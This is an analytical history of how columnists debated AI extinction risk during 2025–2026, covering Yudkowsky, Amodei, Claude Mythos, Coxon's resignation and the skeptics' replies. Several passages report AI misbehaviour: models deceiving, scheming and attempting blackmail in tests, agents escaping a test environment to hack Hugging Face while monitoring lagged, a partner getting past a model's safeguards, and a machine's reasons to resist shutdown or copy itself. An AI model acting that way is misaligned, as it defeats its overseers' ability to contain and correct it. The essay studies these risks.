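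The column offers little evidence for that certainty. One example, from the book, was a model that asked for donations on X and came to own more than $51 million in cryptocurrency. It had a human handler, and most of the fortune was a joke coin that a stranger created and speculators bid up, so the story is mostly about speculators. Dowd's reporting from Washington was more valuable. Soares had visited members of Congress that week, and said the sympathetic ones kept quiet for fear of sounding "too doom-ery". Technology companies had put more than $200 million into political groups opposed to candidates who wanted to slow AI down.

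In an October interview, Klein asked Yudkowsky about critics who thought AI would stall well short of superintelligence. HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) quoted his explanation for the spending that alarmed the bubble columnists. He said the companies were investing $500 billion to sell employers $2,000 subscriptions, not to sell people $20 ones. The arithmetic supports him, since bringing in $500 billion in a year would take about two billion people paying $20 a month, or about 21 million subscriptions at $2,000 a month. On this view, the investors would get their money back only if AI did the work of employees.

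Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complained that Yudkowsky had spent the interview on what superintelligence would do without explaining how anyone would build it. He compared this to a bioethics conference talk on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. When pressed, he wrote, people like Yudkowsky said that a slightly superhuman AI would build a better one, and so on. He called this argument "a rhetorical sleight-of-hand" and said the best coding models still struggled to produce anything much more advanced than simple demonstrations.

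One reader, who said he worked on the safety of superintelligence and doubted that language models would lead to it, gave the better version of the analogy. He said that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and founders of the field warned that it might kill everyone, people would be right to discuss fences. Later events also counted against Newport in the dispute over building methods. His description of coding models was out of date within months, and by November 2026 METR credited AI with most of a sharp acceleration in Anthropic's progress, a modest form of the process he had dismissed.

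On October 22 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement made a policy demand, like the pause letter, and named extinction, like the one-sentence statement of May 2023. It did not say how to measure consensus or enforce a ban. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

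## January to August 2026: coding agents, Claude Mythos and renewed urgency

In late 2025, columnists were asking whether investors in AI would get their money back, but by mid-February 2026 some were asking about the threat to their readers' jobs. Two events renewed the urgency. Early in the year, coding agents began to finish substantial pieces of software work, and in April Anthropic decided not to sell a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. Most columnists wrote about jobs in February, cyberattacks in April and May, and increasingly the power that AI would give to a few companies and governments, rather than returning to the risk of extinction.

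### Coding agents and jobs

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again until the program works. Around the turn of the year, updates to the main models made these agents much better. Spotify said in February that its best developers had not written a line of code since December. Axios said in an April column that software companies had lost $2 trillion in value as investors realized, week by week, what the new models could do.

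John Herrman of New York magazine called this "yet another swing in popular narratives about AI" in *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (February 2, 2026). He attributed much of the new enthusiasm to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The most widely shared warning was "Something Big Is Happening", an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer. He wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job, and that the same would happen in law, finance, medicine and accounting in one to five years, if not sooner. Gary Marcus objected that Shumer had ignored what the models still could not do, according to Business Insider's *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* (2026).

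Shumer's argument is weakest where it moves from programming to other professions. An agent can run a program and learn at once that it has failed, but a contract with a bad clause may look fine until somebody sues. Other professions may therefore change later than programming, though they won't necessarily be spared.

Will Bunch accepted most of Shumer's warning in his February 19 column for The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI's authoritarianism a bigger threat than Trump's?* His main example was Cleveland.com, whose editor, Chris Quinn, used AI to write stories from his reporters' notes and had scolded a student who didn't want to work that way. Bunch wrongly called January the worst month for layoffs since 2009. It had the most announced job cuts of any January since 2009, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks them, and employers blamed AI for only about 7 percent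 of those cuts.

Bunch mostly blamed the people who own companies. He wrote that Quinn needed AI because the paper's corporate parent had made him lay off a third of his unionized newsroom in 2019. The layoffs support Bunch's view that owners decide who loses a job, but they also make Cleveland.com a poor example of AI replacing people, because they happened years before the agents existed. Bunch wanted to keep AI out of schools and colleges and to regulate data centers strictly. He gave rogue AI one sentence: "And did I mention the whole 'robots take over the world' scenario?"

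### Amodei and the pendulum

Claude Code's success gave Dario Amodei a large audience, and he used it to warn people about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January as the sequel to his hopeful 2024 essay, he explained why politicians had stopped worrying. He wrote that when fear peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", talking like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his account, the backlash divided people by party, and by 2025 opportunity rather than risk was driving political decisions. Amodei thought the timing was terrible, because the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

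His history leaves out the AI companies' role. He signed the 2023 extinction statement himself, so the alarm did not come only from the fringe. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and he and Altman wrote about abundance and beating China. There probably was a backlash against excitable activists, but politicians were also hearing optimistic accounts of AI from the companies selling it.

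Amodei asked readers to imagine that his "country of geniuses" appeared in about 2027, with a population of 50 million. He thought a national security adviser would have five worries. The country might have hostile goals. Terrorists might recruit some of its people, or a dictator or a company might use the country to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could put millions out of work, and the speed of change could be destabilizing in unforeseen ways.

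On the first worry, which is close to the old fear of extinction, he rejected both of the usual answers. He disagreed that AI does only what people tell it, because models had already deceived, schemed and attempted blackmail in tests. He also rejected the view that training must produce a machine that seeks power, which he called a vague argument mistaken for a proof. Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text, instead of pursuing one goal relentlessly. He feared that some of these personalities would be persistent and destructive, and that this would matter more as models became more capable.

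This version is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's, since it requires only that some faults survive testing. But it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's advice about policy. He wanted limited rules until evidence justified stronger ones. Yet he thought AI might be able to build its own successors within one or two years, which would leave legislators very little time to notice the evidence and act on it.

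Amodei also had a business to promote. Herrman reminded readers that Anthropic was reportedly worth about $350 billion, and the claim that excellent engineers now hand nearly all their coding to AI also advertises Claude Code. But the warnings had drawbacks for him too, because David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already put him among the "doomers" and "committed leftists". Herrman was more troubled by the gap between Amodei's confident predictions and his hesitant proposals, which he called "half-convinced shoulds and maybes". He thought American politics was forcing the industry to split along party lines, with Amodei cast as the liberal and Musk as the MAGA accelerationist, although both were raising as much money as they could and racing each other.

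### Mythos and the common enemy

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Its hacking skill came from a general improvement in writing and reasoning about code rather than from training specifically for hacking, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model could also often work out how to exploit the flaws, mostly without human help. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

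Thomas Friedman interrupted his columns on the war with Iran to write *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* (Friedman, 2026). He translated the company's statement as "Holy cow! Superintelligent AI is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area." If the tool became widely available, he wrote, every criminal and terrorist could do what only intelligence agencies and experts had been able to do. He imagined a child telling their mother after school that they and their friends had taken down the power grid.

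The joke went beyond the evidence, because nothing Anthropic announced that day showed a model blacking out a city. Cal Newport complained in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Friedman had subjected millions of readers to an alarming column. But some evidence came from outside Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that month that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could both find and exploit critical flaws.

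Friedman again relied on Craig Mundie, who proposed that governments and companies control who gets such models, use the time gained to distribute defensive tools, and build protected networks for essential services together with China. In May, Friedman expanded the case for working with Beijing in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026). The two countries had long planted malicious software in each other's systems, but each refrained from causing a blackout because the other could do the same. Mundie compared this to nuclear deterrence. Such deterrence does not stop "two guys in a cave with a laptop", because they have no power grid that could be attacked in return.

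This was a better argument than the one in Friedman's 2025 column, which had called for an AI referee inside every product. He now asked for cooperation on one danger that both governments could see, and his proposal didn't depend on solving the alignment problem first. His comparison with Nixon and Mao is less convincing, because they drew together against a common enemy, the Soviet Union, while Friedman's plan would require each government to restrain its own companies. Three of the seven companies he wanted to include, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, had also released models that anyone could download, and nobody can control the distribution of a model after that.

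Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, made a similar appeal in a Boston Globe guest essay, *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (Reif, 2026), which called the announcement "a fire bell in the night". He wanted official talks with China about uses of AI that both would rule out, informal exchanges between experts to build trust, and an American panel with perhaps three months to advise Congress. He dismissed critics who thought the risks were overstated, arguing that Mythos's successors would do whatever it could not. That may be true, but it means no test of Mythos could count against his argument. He also wrote that the two governments had not yet begun a conversation, although their officials had met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI's risks. Little came of that meeting, which supports his point about mistrust.

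Before the May summit in Beijing, Axios' *Trump's legacy week* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI for the first time. The summit was mainly about trade, according to Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026). Friedman had written that later would be too late, but the two governments did not announce a dialogue on AI until September.

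### Was the left ignoring AI?

Other writers thought the left should have been the most alarmed about AI but was refusing to look at it. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in the newsletter Transformer on February 16, Kagan-Kans (2026) quoted versions of the claim that a language model only predicts the next word from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. He traced the claim to the linguist Emily Bender and the phrase "stochastic parrots". He thought it was perhaps defensible in 2023, but that by 2026 it left the debate about a threat to billions of livelihoods to the right. He treated Bernie Sanders as a rare exception.

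His quotations support his argument less than he thought. A writer or one of Bunch's readers can believe that a chatbot understands nothing and still fear what an employer will do with it. But he was right that people who are sure AI is autocomplete have little reason to prepare for better systems.

The technology writer Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. The video game site Aftermath took up his complaint that most of this conversation serves as advertising for the industry. Catherine Bracy, whose group TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 organizations working on AI rules in California, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans in *The Critics are Right*. She thought the left had policies but no story about what AI would do to people's children, relationships and sense of themselves. The most compelling argument for regulation she had heard came from Steve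 Bannon, in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat.

On the day of the Mythos announcement in April, vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026) asked in The Nation whether billionaires or citizens would control a technology that would define much of the future.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the harshest version of the charge in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, which compared the left's treatment of AI to the right's treatment of climate change. Skeptics had said that chatbots could not reason, then that no serious business used them, then that AI was a bubble. Meanwhile, the length of the coding tasks that AI could finish had grown, on METR's measure, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. Bregman also corrected a statistic popular in columns that called AI a bubble. The MIT group's finding that 95 percent of organizations had no measurable return included the 80 percent that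 had never run a pilot. Of the companies that did use AI, about a quarter succeeded within six months.

Bregman was right about the skeptics' record, but his climate analogy makes the forecasts seem better founded than they are. Physicists can explain why more carbon dioxide warms the planet, while METR's line extends a trend that nobody can derive from first principles.

Bregman worried about hacking and about terrorists using chatbots to make biological weapons, but he called power "the deepest risk of all". In his account, rulers granted people rights because they needed their taxes, labor and military service. Governments that live on oil money often don't need those things, and their citizens have fewer rights. If machines did most of the work, Bregman argued, whoever owned them would not need the public either. He took this idea, the "intelligence curse", from the researchers Luke Drago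 and Rudolf Laine. He admitted that Norway had managed its oil well. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so a country's institutions may matter more than the source of its wealth.

Bregman opposed a moratorium because he thought data centers stopped in California would be built in Texas, and those stopped in Texas would be built in Abu Dhabi. He wanted expert government testers, treaties like those on nuclear weapons, and many more data centers in Europe. His objection to a moratorium works against a ban in one state or country but is weaker against an international one, because governments that could agree on his treaties could also agree to a pause. Unlike most writers in this history, Bregman had changed his mind. In November, in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, he recalled that he had once thought young researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent.

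### Who holds the switch

The Guardian columnist Emma Brockes changed her mind about AI risk the week Mythos was announced, but her reason was a New Yorker investigation she had just read, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In *It’s finally happened* (April 8), she wrote that she had previously worried only about her income and her children's job prospects. She now described machines that might pretend to obey, copy themselves and wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. Few columnists that spring wrote so much about extinction.

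Her case was largely about Altman, whom she called "a corporate grifter". A dishonest chief executive would make dangerous technology more dangerous, but even an honest one would not know how to align it. Two days later, in *AI products are reaching further into our lives* (2026), her colleague Van Badham asked who should have this kind of power and what people should do when the wrong person has it.

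Columnists also worried about the government's power over AI companies. The Defense Department had quarreled with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models, and had labeled Anthropic a security risk. Ezra Klein discussed the dispute in March with a former AI adviser to Trump's White House, in the episode *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026). On April 8 a panel of federal judges refused to block the label, according to The San Juan Daily Star's *Anthropic’s restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (2026).

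In June Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, found a way around some of them. The administration then used its export powers to bar anyone abroad, and any foreigner in the United States, from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off. In his June 16 column, quoted at length in New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026), Ross Douthat treated this as the start of a long struggle over "who actually gets to rule". He thought it could lead to the government nationalizing the companies in all but name, or to the companies taking over the government. He added that other countries had just learned that Washington would "control the on-off switch" if their economies ran on American models.

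In November 2023 Klein had written that OpenAI had no off button. The administration had now found a way to shut off a product already on sale, though Anthropic could still train its next model.

### Klein's public agenda

In his May 31 column, which The San Juan Daily Star reprinted as *There's something else we should be worrying about*, Klein thought this attention to harm had crowded out the question of how AI could benefit the public. He did not think the benefits would come by themselves. AlphaFold was possible only because scientists had spent decades filling a public database with known protein structures, partly with government money.

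Based on that example, he proposed that the government pay for new data sets and clean up its own. It would buy computing power for universities, which could not compete with Goldman Sachs for it. It would also promise to buy solutions that companies had little reason to look for, such as drugs for rare diseases, as it had done with Covid vaccines. An AI system could help people with their taxes and guide them through government services. He wrote that perhaps the public should also control at least one model as good as the best private ones.

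This was much fuller than Ben Buchanan's answer when Klein asked him what government should do about AGI. Klein called it "the barest sketch", and it covered only half of the subject, since none of it would restrain a developer. The publicly controlled model is the hardest part to reconcile with the spring's news, because if it matched Mythos, the government would have to keep it from most of the public too.

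Critics focused on that proposal. *The government has no business in AI*, a reply from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, ran in the Washington Examiner on June 7. It predicted that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. It also argued that officials would have to outbid the richest companies in history for engineers and chips, then put the data centers wherever powerful legislators wanted them. These are good reasons not to build such a model from scratch. But the reply conceded that government is "pretty good at collecting and distributing data", which is what Klein thought AI most needed from government.

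### Newport against "doom trolling"

In June, Cal Newport's Times guest essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* attacked companies for solemnly describing the harm their products may do and then continuing to make them. His example was Anthropic's new report "When A.I. Builds Itself", which discussed the possibility that AI would soon design its own successors and that people might lose control of them. The company wrote that slowing down would be good if it were possible, but that less careful rivals would keep going. Newport asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it.

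He argued that if the companies believed their warnings, they had to stop work at once and lobby for everyone else to stop. Otherwise, they were frightening millions of people for money. He rejected the excuse about rivals by recalling that the American biotechnology industry asked governments for limits rather than rushing to clone humans before China could.

The first half of the dilemma is a strong criticism of Anthropic, which had asked for narrow rules when its own account of the danger seemed to call for much more. The second half is less fair. Newport suspected that the April alarm over Mythos was a publicity stunt, reasoning that Anthropic could have added Fable's safeguards then, but the company had said in April that it still needed to develop them. The export order also suggests that officials took the danger seriously, though Newport read it partly as calling Anthropic's bluff.

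His remedy could also backfire. If the reports might hurt the companies in court, as he warned, the companies have a reason to stop publishing them. A reader on his website pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew about the risks of their products in the 1970s and hid them. The employees who signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024 had complained of too little disclosure. Newport's proposal to make government testing compulsory before release was better, because the tests would show whether a claimed danger was real or a bluff. Trump's June order had made such tests voluntary.

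Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, also sympathized with people who called Anthropic's statements marketing, but in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* he wrote that Fable made other leading models feel "small and dumb". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argued, contrary to Newport, that the company had understated the danger of AI that improves itself. It cited Anthropic's figures that AI wrote 80 percent of the company's code and that a typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. The figures show that Anthropic had already handed over much of the work of building its models to AI, though eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, since agents can write a great deal that nobody needs.

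## September to December 2026: extinction warnings return

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He told The Wall Street Journal that he did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build self-improving AI. He had worked on pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined that year because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Within two days columnists were again arguing about whether AI would kill everyone.

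### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Coxon explained his resignation in a thread that Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprinted. He expected AI systems to soon be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". The people building them, he wrote, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt, saying that in his experience executives and senior researchers expressed their fears in private and toned them down for the press.

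He also answered Cal Newport, who had asked the companies in June why anyone who believed this would keep building. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's office chat.

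Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". He thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

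According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. So did Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei. Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

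The thread and the replies are good evidence that some of the people who build these systems are afraid of them, but weaker evidence of how many are. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thought the fear of extinction was misplaced, guessed in his newsletter Interconnects that a substantial group at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, held views like Coxon's. Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate, and he did not show how he reached it.

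### The audience

Leike's posts about OpenAI's "shiny products" in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about a million views in two days. By Lichtenberg's count in Fortune, Coxon's announcement passed 100 million within days. His colleague Forlini (2026) put it above 150 million on the afternoon of September 10, about 25 times Leike's figure. X counts how often it displays a post, not how many people read it, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference.

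Coxon was less senior than Leike or Hinton and said nothing obviously new, but Lichtenberg thought the public had changed. In polls, opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity bills. There was no such anger to amplify Hinton's warning when he left Google in 2023.

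Lichtenberg's second explanation was what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and therefore repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

Lambert pointed to more immediate causes. Coxon had arranged an exclusive interview with the Journal before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also told safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the post, which he considered normal practice. But he thought nobody involved had expected a response on this scale. He compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had dried out.

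One of those events was the Hugging Face attack, which Coxon had called a warning shot. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when some of them broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The misbehavior went on for months, and Lambert noted that OpenAI missed some of the hacks for weeks. In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including cofounders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon's warning therefore reached people who had recently read about AI agents escaping a test environment.

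### The alarmed

In *Begun the AI Wars Have*, Charlie Sykes (2026), a former conservative radio host who now writes against Trump, granted that "one alarmist post by a disgruntled ex-employee" does not mean an apocalypse is coming. He was alarmed because other insiders agreed. He quoted Hubinger, as well as Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and wrote that his job had been to prevent such a catastrophe.

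The best answer to Sykes is that these witnesses are not independent. They work at a few companies in one city, know one another and read the same things, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers. Lambert described a "religious energy" among staff at the leading laboratories, especially at Anthropic. Christiano belongs to the same circle, but his support is stronger evidence than the others' because he had been one of its optimists and changed his mind.

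In his Free Press essay "Yes, AI Might Really Kill Us All", Kokotajlo told readers that they did not need inside knowledge. He wrote in the opening, which Sykes quoted, that Anthropic and OpenAI openly say they are racing to train AI that improves itself and eventually becomes superintelligent. If they succeed, he argued, that would be a "reckless gamble with our lives". Anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary therefore has to explain why the companies' plans will fail or why success would be safe.

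People offered both explanations. Newport denied that the companies could build such a thing, and others denied that it would be so dangerous if they did. Kokotajlo called his second step "fairly obvious", but it is the step people have disputed since 2023.

On the left, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In February, Kagan-Kans had listed The Nation among the magazines that ran pieces dismissing language models as next-word predictors.

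Andrew Day, a senior editor at The American Conservative, admitted in *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026) that he agreed with Ezra Klein. He quoted a recent episode of Klein's podcast, in which Klein said that the physical world now depends on a layer of code, that AI systems move through that code more naturally than people do, and that "right now, the AIs are not acting reliably". Day thought the Hugging Face attack had turned this from science fiction into established fact. He also thought digital systems had become so much a part of ordinary life that people should take any threat to them seriously.

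This is the easiest of the arguments for alarm to defend, because it rests on a real event, but it also proves less than the others. If an agent hacks a company without permission, its makers could not control it that day. Someone can accept this and still think, as Newport did, that the likely result is expensive trouble with computers.

### The unpersuaded

In his September 14 column *Will AI destroy humanity?*, Rich Lowry (2026), the editor of National Review, argued that a hostile machine would have to act in the real world to destroy humanity, for example by launching missiles or releasing a virus. He said that it could not do this without a body, and that people could unplug it. He thought the risk of a malicious person using AI to design a virus was a different problem, and one that needed safeguards.

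Lowry was right to separate the two, and people who warn of extinction often slide from one to the other. But his claim about unplugging holds only if people know where the machine is and want to stop it. OpenAI took weeks to notice some of its agents' hacks, and unplugging one machine won't stop a program that has copied itself to other people's computers. A machine without a body can also pay or persuade people to act for it. One commenter on Newport's website suggested a cruder mechanism, cutting off electricity, water and communications and letting people starve. That would be an immense disaster, though some people would probably survive it.

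In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026), who writes for a publication connected to Stratechery, went through the standard catastrophes. He pointed out that biological weapons are very hard to make, that launching nuclear missiles takes several people at several stages, and that banks keep backups disconnected from any network. These are good reasons to doubt any particular story, but they are less reassuring against a system much cleverer than the people who guard the missiles and backups, because it could get in through them. The main disagreement is over whether such a system is coming.

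He also attacked the people giving the warnings, calling the staff of AI companies "zealous ideologues with high IQs" who knew little of the world outside San Francisco. He wanted the public to treat them like fringe activists who are sometimes right and often wrong. He recalled that in 2019 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that in 2025 Amodei had warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

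The insiders' record is mixed. GPT-2 was harmless, but Amodei gave his forecast about jobs up to five years, so it has not failed yet. The insiders have also predicted the speed of AI's improvement better than most of their critics. Lambert, who shared much of Sharp's irritation, admitted that the early believers had "been right again and again" about what AI would be able to do, but added that this does not make them right about what comes next.

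Newport published a short essay on the controversy and then three follow-up points on his website. He maintained, as he had in 2025, that the companies were many breakthroughs away from a superintelligence and were counting on the models to make those breakthroughs. He added that Silicon Valley futurists have been promoting that idea since the 1960s.

A reader replied that at the start of 2026 the best models scored under 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a very hard test of reasoning without language, and that they had solved it completely by September. The reply counts against Newport's view of how many breakthroughs are missing and how long each one takes, though it does not show that superintelligence is close.

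His second, more original point was that belief in superintelligence is dangerous even if superintelligence is a fantasy, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on this belief. By his account, OpenAI had taken a common kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed the restrictions and run many copies with poor containment, all to do well on one hacking test. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest.

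The same reader objected that agents from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped their test environments, so the ideology of two companies could not be the whole explanation. Newport's conclusion still holds, since companies that are careless for commercial reasons need rules too. Newport now wanted government to intervene, because the Anthropic employees' remarks had convinced him that such people were "far too weird" to act reasonably. Coxon also wanted government to intervene, though the two disagreed about almost everything else.

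Newport assured readers that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow AI overall, because systems that predict protein structures and drive cars rely little on language models. He understated what would be lost. OpenAI's work included a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, that Lambert counted among the year's breakthroughs.

Lambert's own essay is the most useful of the skeptical ones, because it addresses the mechanism that worried Hubinger. People who expect an intelligence explosion reason that progress is fast, that it already depends on AI tools and that those tools are superhuman at some things, so AI will improve itself until it is superhuman at everything. Lambert argued that models are extraordinary at mathematics and programming but poor at intuition and creativity, and that people still have to decide how an organization uses its computing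 power. He therefore expected "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up research but each round of improvement yields less than they predict. He thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and wanted people to debate more probable disasters, such as attacks on power systems.

Two months later, METR estimated that AI had caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, which suggests that the returns were already large but does not settle whether they will keep growing. A reader who admired the essay objected instead that the agents at OpenAI had escaped control without any self-improvement. Lambert had been somewhat reassured that the agents were, "when you squint", doing what people had told them to do. The reader answered that somebody will eventually give every widely used system a careless or malicious instruction. This is a strong reply, and it is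 awkward for Lambert, who supports open models, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined because he thought such debates were a poor way to find the truth. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on November 23, opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI kills nearly everyone, under the heading "Really? Really?" Pinker noted that 2027 was about six weeks away. Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarked that this made extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

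The countdown is less damaging than it looks, because the killing in the scenario comes in mid-2030. An uneventful New Year in 2028 would refute the forecast about the technology but would not test the forecast about extinction. Pinker made a better argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that being clever does not make a machine want anything, including power. In his view, people assume that it does because evolution gave humans both cleverness and ambition.

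Believers in the danger mostly accept that a machine's aims do not follow from its intelligence, and this is part of what frightens them. If so, nothing guarantees that its aims will be good, and almost any aim gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. Pinker's argument works well against the fear of an evil machine but does little to address the risk from an indifferent one.

### Who gains from the fear

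Many writers asked who wanted people to believe that AI could kill everyone, rather than whether it could. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argued that insiders who say their product could end the world are also saying that their work matters more than anyone else's and deserves enormous investment. In The Intercept, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) complained that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons. In Britain, Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* called extinction a story that the industry had imposed on the public.

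Writers on the right had a similar suspicion but blamed different people. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) argued that AI companies wanted a government-protected cartel to save them from bankruptcy, and that Democrats would help in exchange for control over what AI tells people. He called this "the COVID playbook", in which frightened people accept what they would normally refuse. Lind (2026) drew the same comparison in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, published in UnHerd.

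The theory that warnings of doom are advertising explains an executive's warnings better than those of Coxon, who gave up his job, or Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan. Strom's version is harder to refute, because a company that wanted protection from competitors would ask for regulation. The test is whether the rules would bind the companies that ask for them. A request for a license that only Anthropic and OpenAI could afford would support Strom, but a request to halt their own largest training runs would not.

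Brian Merchant, who had defended the left's record on AI in the spring, did not think AI would exterminate anyone. But in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026), he thought the idea might help the movement against the technology companies, given how much harm they were doing. His position is shrewd and a little uncomfortable, since it welcomes a belief he considers false.

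Other columnists made arguments that did not depend on believing extinction was likely. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asked why private companies should have such power over the future, whatever the odds of extinction. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, the business professor Scott Galloway (2026) imagined Robert Oppenheimer raising venture capital in 1946 and selling nuclear weapons to Procter & Gamble. Galloway admitted that he did not know what was going on, but he was certain that a few companies were taking the profits and leaving the public with the risks. Ross Douthat had asked in June who would rule if the companies and the government fought over AI. Galloway's comparison suggests nationalization as the answer, but after the fight over Anthropic's Fable, it was hard to be sure that nationalization would be safer.

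### Klein and Narayanan

On October 9, Klein gave the opposing case a full episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*. His guest was Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the thesis that AI is a normal technology. The introduction presents the dispute as a question of whether AI is an alien mind, or a new species that makes every historical comparison useless, or whether it is close enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that people already have a road map for dealing with it.

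Klein had interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky almost exactly a year earlier. Yudkowsky and Narayanan disagree about whether intelligence would give an AI the power to make things happen, which Lowry and Sharp doubted. Narayanan had argued in 2025 that ordinary precautions could contain even a very capable system.

The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. The agents got access that nobody had given them, as Yudkowsky would predict. But they did limited damage and got out through ordinary failures, such as weak containment and slow monitoring, as Narayanan would predict. His view implies that the companies should have stopped the agents easily, so he would need to explain why companies with so much money and warning did not.

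### Bans, pacing and talks with China

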